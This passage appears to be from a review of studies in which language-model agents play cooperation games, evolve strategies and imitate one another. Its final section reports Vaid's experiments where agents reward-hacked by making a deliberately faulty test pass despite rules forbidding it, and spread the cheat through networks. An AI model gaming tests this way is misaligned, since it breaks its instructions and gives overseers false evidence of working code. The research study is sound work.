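The reshuffled networks of Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues are a better test, because the agents had the same number of neighbours and the same kind of information throughout. When agents kept the same neighbours, cooperation was 5.3 points higher on the grid and 4.7 points lower on the uneven network. But these agents saw only the previous round, so they had no record of how a lasting neighbour had treated them before that. They also had to make the same choice towards every neighbour, the restriction that made the human version a poor test of context preservation.

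Qiu (2025) removed both restrictions in *NetworkGames*. Fifty agents played a separate game with each neighbour, for payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, and remembered their recent moves with that neighbour. Cooperation was highest on a regular network where every agent had four neighbours, and it declined as more links connected agents at random. But in Cohen and colleagues' simulations, fixed random partners sustained cooperation as well as neighbours on a grid did. One possible reason for the difference is that Qiu also told agents how their other neighbours had behaved.

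Qiu also gave each agent a Myers-Briggs personality type. In two-player games, "feeling" agents cooperated on 76 percent of moves and "thinking" agents on 22 percent, so changing a word or two in the prompt greatly changed how often agents cooperated. All the networks were fixed, so the study tested the effect of how partnerships are arranged but not of how long they last.

Tonini and Galke (2025), in *Super-additive Cooperation in Language Model Agents*, divided six agents into two teams and let players end a match early. With two of the three models they tried, agents cooperated more when they played both teammates and rivals in a contest between teams than when they played everyone without teams or played only members of the other team. However, the researchers also changed the stated goal, from a high personal score to a high group score or both, so the agents may have been responding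 to that instruction as much as to the tournament's structure.

A direct test of context preservation would have to let each agent remember all its partners and treat each one separately, and vary only whether agents kept the same partners. It would also have to let agents adopt one another's strategies between games, which none of these four studies did.

### Cooperation that ignores the payoffs

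The models may respond weakly to changing partners because they cooperate by default. Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, using a game in which they could calculate when cooperation was pointless. Six players start with 40 units each and contribute 0, 2 or 4 units in each of ten rounds. If the group contributes less than 120 units in total, a catastrophe destroys everyone's savings with probability p (here the risk, not a strategy's response to cooperation). When the risk is zero, every unit contributed is lost.

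Four of the five models contributed about an equal share of the target at every risk above zero, and four of the five also contributed when there was no risk. When asked separately, several correctly identified which action paid more at each risk level, but their contributions hardly changed. When one model played with five programmed partners that never contributed, the target was out of reach and the best response was to give nothing, but no model did this consistently.

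The wording of the prompt mattered more. The original prompt labelled the common pool a climate account and included two hints at an equal split. Removing the moral language made little difference, but most models contributed less at zero risk when the researchers told them that only their own payoff mattered. If all the agents in a population cooperate, it may therefore be only because the instructions suggested it.

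Two more papers examine this sensitivity to wording. *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (2026) recommends auditing these simulations for robustness before basing scientific claims on them. Its case study keeps a ten-round prisoner's dilemma fixed and varies the agent's persona, the description of the game and the format of its memory, with 30 runs per version. *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations* (2026) uses a similar test. Both play the models against copies of themselves and against four fixed programs, including Tit for Tat and Always Defect, so they can also show whether an agent retaliates. Simulations with language models need checks on wording in addition to the checks on payoffs and error rates that Axelrod's simulations needed.

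### Selection or biased rewriting

Unlike the studies described so far, *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (Vallinder and Hughes, 2024) lets agents inherit strategies from other agents. Twelve agents each write a strategy and start with 10 units. In each of twelve rounds they meet in pairs. One agent in each pair chooses how much to give, and the other receives twice that amount. No two agents meet twice, so they cannot return favours directly. But the giver sees how generous the recipient was in the previous round, how generous the recipient's partner in that round had been before that, and so on for up to three steps.

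The richer half of the agents survives. Six new agents then see the survivors' strategies and scores, and write their own strategies by modifying the survivors'. Each run lasts ten generations, and each of three models has five runs.

Donations grew substantially in three of the five runs with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. GPT-4o's agents became slightly less generous in all five of theirs, and Gemini 1.5 Flash showed no reliable improvement. In the three successful Claude runs, agents gave away 50 to 54 percent of their resources in the first generation, compared with 44 and 47 percent in the other two. Vallinder and Hughes suggest that initial cooperation must pass a threshold for donations to grow, though five runs are too few to establish this. When agents could also spend resources to reduce another agent's, more of the Claude runs improved, while Gemini's agents punished in 14 percent of encounters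 and ended up with fewer resources.

It is unclear whether selection caused these changes. New Claude agents were often more generous than the survivors whose advice they had modified, and new GPT-4o agents were often less generous. Donations could therefore rise or fall through rewriting alone, even if the survivors were chosen at random. Axelrod's mutations were not biased toward generosity in this way. Vallinder and Hughes acknowledge the problem and say a rigorous test would compare new agents' strategies against a fixed population.

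In *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026) ran the missing control for a different task. Twenty agents answered arithmetic questions, and agents with rewritten versions of successful agents' instructions replaced those that went bankrupt. Accuracy rose from 37 to 94 percent over 25 rounds in a market that fined wrong answers, but fell from 37 to 10 percent in one that charged for answer length. The agents knew nothing about either market, so they could not have planned these changes.

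In the control, the program removed and copied agents at random. Accuracy still rose from 38 to 67 percent, about half the rise in the first market. With only ten runs, this rise was not statistically significant, but the difference between the final accuracies, 94 percent in the first market and 67 percent in the control, was. Selection can clearly change such a population, and rewriting may change it in the same direction. Since these agents did not help or harm each other, the result does not show how much selection and rewriting each contributed to the generosity of Claude's agents.

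### Strategies written in advance

Models can also write a complete strategy before play starts, and the researcher then turns it into a program. This resembles Axelrod's tournaments, with models as the entrants. Zúñiga Bolívar (2026) asked four models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI for 25 aggressive, 25 cooperative and 25 neutral strategies under each of three styles of prompt. The strategies played 1,000-move games with Axelrod's payoffs. A population of twelve agents, each with one of the three attitudes, then evolved. High scorers were more likely to be copied into the next population, and the process continued until only one attitude was left.

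When populations started with equal numbers of each type of agent, cooperation won most often in 10 of the 12 combinations of model and prompt. Aggression won 2 to 27 percent of the 500 runs for each combination, below the one-third expected by chance. Randomly reversing 10 percent of moves helped aggression in all 12 combinations. With these reversals and eight aggressive agents in a starting population of twelve, aggression won 52 to 77 percent of runs, compared with 67 percent expected by chance.

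Zúñiga Bolívar calls this a cooperative bias in the models, but every model supplied as many aggressive strategies as cooperative ones because the researcher asked for them. The runs measure how well the strategies did, and the scores suggest that reciprocity succeeded for the same reasons as in Axelrod's 1980 tournaments. With OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Mini and the plainest prompt, cooperative strategies averaged 3 points per move with each other. Aggressive strategies averaged only 1.08 against them, barely more than the score for mutual defection, so the cooperative strategies must have retaliated almost at once.

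Each company's model had also translated its own strategies into code, so a difference between companies could have come from programming skill. *Not a Monolith* (Zúñiga Bolívar, 2026) used a single model to translate strategies from four Chinese laboratories. With equal starting numbers and the plainest prompt, aggressive strategies won 1 percent of runs for Alibaba's Qwen3-Max and 9 percent for DeepSeek V4 Pro. The average for the four was 5 percent, the same as for the Western models. Cooperative strategies were the most common winners in 6 of 12 combinations with this translator and in 9 of 12 with a different one. The choice of translator can therefore change this count as much as the choice of laboratory might, at least where cooperative and neutral strategies win almost equally often.

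### From pairs to larger groups

Cooperation fared much worse when Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, moved from pairs to groups. They simulated 512 users, each with an assistant that ran on one of three models and had a "collective" or "selfish" instruction. The models had written 9,216 strategies in advance. The assistants played 20-round games in random groups of 4 or 64. They could see how many others had cooperated in the last round, but not who. Each user then compared scores with another user chosen at random, and was more likely to adopt the other's model and instruction if the other had scored higher.

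The table shows the population after 2,000 generations, averaged over 100 runs. Welfare ranges from 0 percent at the worst possible total score to 100 percent at the best.

| Game | Collective users, groups of 4 | Welfare, groups of 4 | Collective users, groups of 64 | Welfare, groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public good | 40% | 65% | 11% | 4% |
| Threshold to avoid a disaster | 18% | 57% | 9% | 23% |
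| Shared resource that regrows | 56% | 91% | 19% | 15% |

The payoffs explain part of the difference. The public goods game doubles each point a player contributes and divides it among the group, so the contributor gets back half a point in a group of 4 but only 0.03 in a group of 64. Willis and colleagues also point to assortment by chance, where collective users happen to land in the same group, an effect that disappears as groups grow. If half of all users are collective, one in sixteen random groups of four will contain only collective users, who do very well, but almost no groups of 64 will.

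A cooperator in these groups cannot retaliate against one defector without hurting the whole group. That may be why cooperation did badly here and well in Zúñiga Bolívar's two-player games, though the studies also used different copying rules. Neither study kept partners together from one generation to the next, so both resemble random mixing.

Population size has a separate effect from group size. Huynh and colleagues calculated from their measured payoffs which of the five models would spread if agents copied higher earners. Within a single group of six, the member who contributes least always earns most, because all six face the same catastrophe. Selection therefore favoured the model that contributed least when the population was only six. In a population of 30 that formed random groups of six, agents could also compare themselves with members of groups that had failed. At moderate and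 high risk, selection then favoured a model that contributed exactly its fair share.

### Cheating between neighbours

In the last two studies, imitation followed a formula that the researchers wrote. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) observed agents that could see their neighbours' work and decide for themselves what to do with it. Reward hacking means getting a passing grade by exploiting a flaw in the grading. Each agent had to solve a programming problem in which one test expected a wrong answer, so correct code always failed. The instructions forbade tailoring code to the tests and told agents to report a task they could not complete. An agent counted as cheating if it made the faulty test pass.

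Vaid built twelve networks of 256 agents, using OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna. Each agent had six neighbours and saw the code those neighbours had submitted in the previous round. One planted agent cheated in every round, and 64 others always submitted honest code. Among agents with at least one cheating neighbour, 44 percent cheated, compared with 2 percent of the rest. Where the honest agents stayed silent, the share of cheaters on the first problem grew from 11 percent in the round after the planted cheat to 30 percent three rounds later. The share reached 34 percent in random networks and 26 percent in clustered ones, but the experiment was too small to establish that difference.

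Neighbours also share other influences, so the comparison of 44 and 2 percent does not by itself prove copying. For example, in another of Vaid's experiments, seeing six honest teammates fail the test led 14 percent of agents to cheat. The evidence that exposure causes cheating comes from smaller tests in which only the visible record changed. 44 percent of Luna agents cheated when the record showed no accepted cheat, and 96 percent did when it showed one. In a further test, a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance cut the rate from 96 to 68 percent. Even after an AI reviewer had rejected nearly every cheat, 34 percent of the agents who saw a cheat also cheated.

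Agents in Cohen and colleagues' model copy a neighbour only if it scored higher. The agents in Vaid's networks copied a cheat without any label showing that it had succeeded, which looks more like following what others do. But they could find out that it worked by running the visible tests themselves. Vaid considers both that a cheat signals what the group tolerates and that it supplies a technique. The effect of the labels supports the first explanation, and the copying of rejected cheats supports the second. At least in the experiment where Vaid checked, the agents wrote original code for every cheat rather than duplicating the text.

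The networks also differ from the prisoner's dilemma, where a defector whose lasting partners copy it soon faces other defectors and loses its advantage. A cheating agent in the networks loses nothing when its neighbours cheat too, so keeping the same neighbours does not limit cheating in the same way. The networks show that behaviour can pass between neighbours who imitate each other, but they do not test whether lasting ties protect cooperation.

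The spread of cheats also depended on the task and the model. On a second problem, none of the 3,055 submissions in the networks was a cheat. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. Vaid cites work by Hu and colleagues in which an earlier Claude model copied such cheats far more often than an OpenAI model, so the ranking of models may not hold in other settings.

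Honest agents could not punish a cheater, but they could post a warning that named the faulty test and the rule. In the networks, the cheating rate after three rounds was 12 percent with warnings and 30 percent without them. The timing of warnings mattered in the smaller teams, where 20 percent of agents cheated after a warning if the record left the cheat unlabelled, and 82 percent did if the record showed that the cheat had already been accepted.
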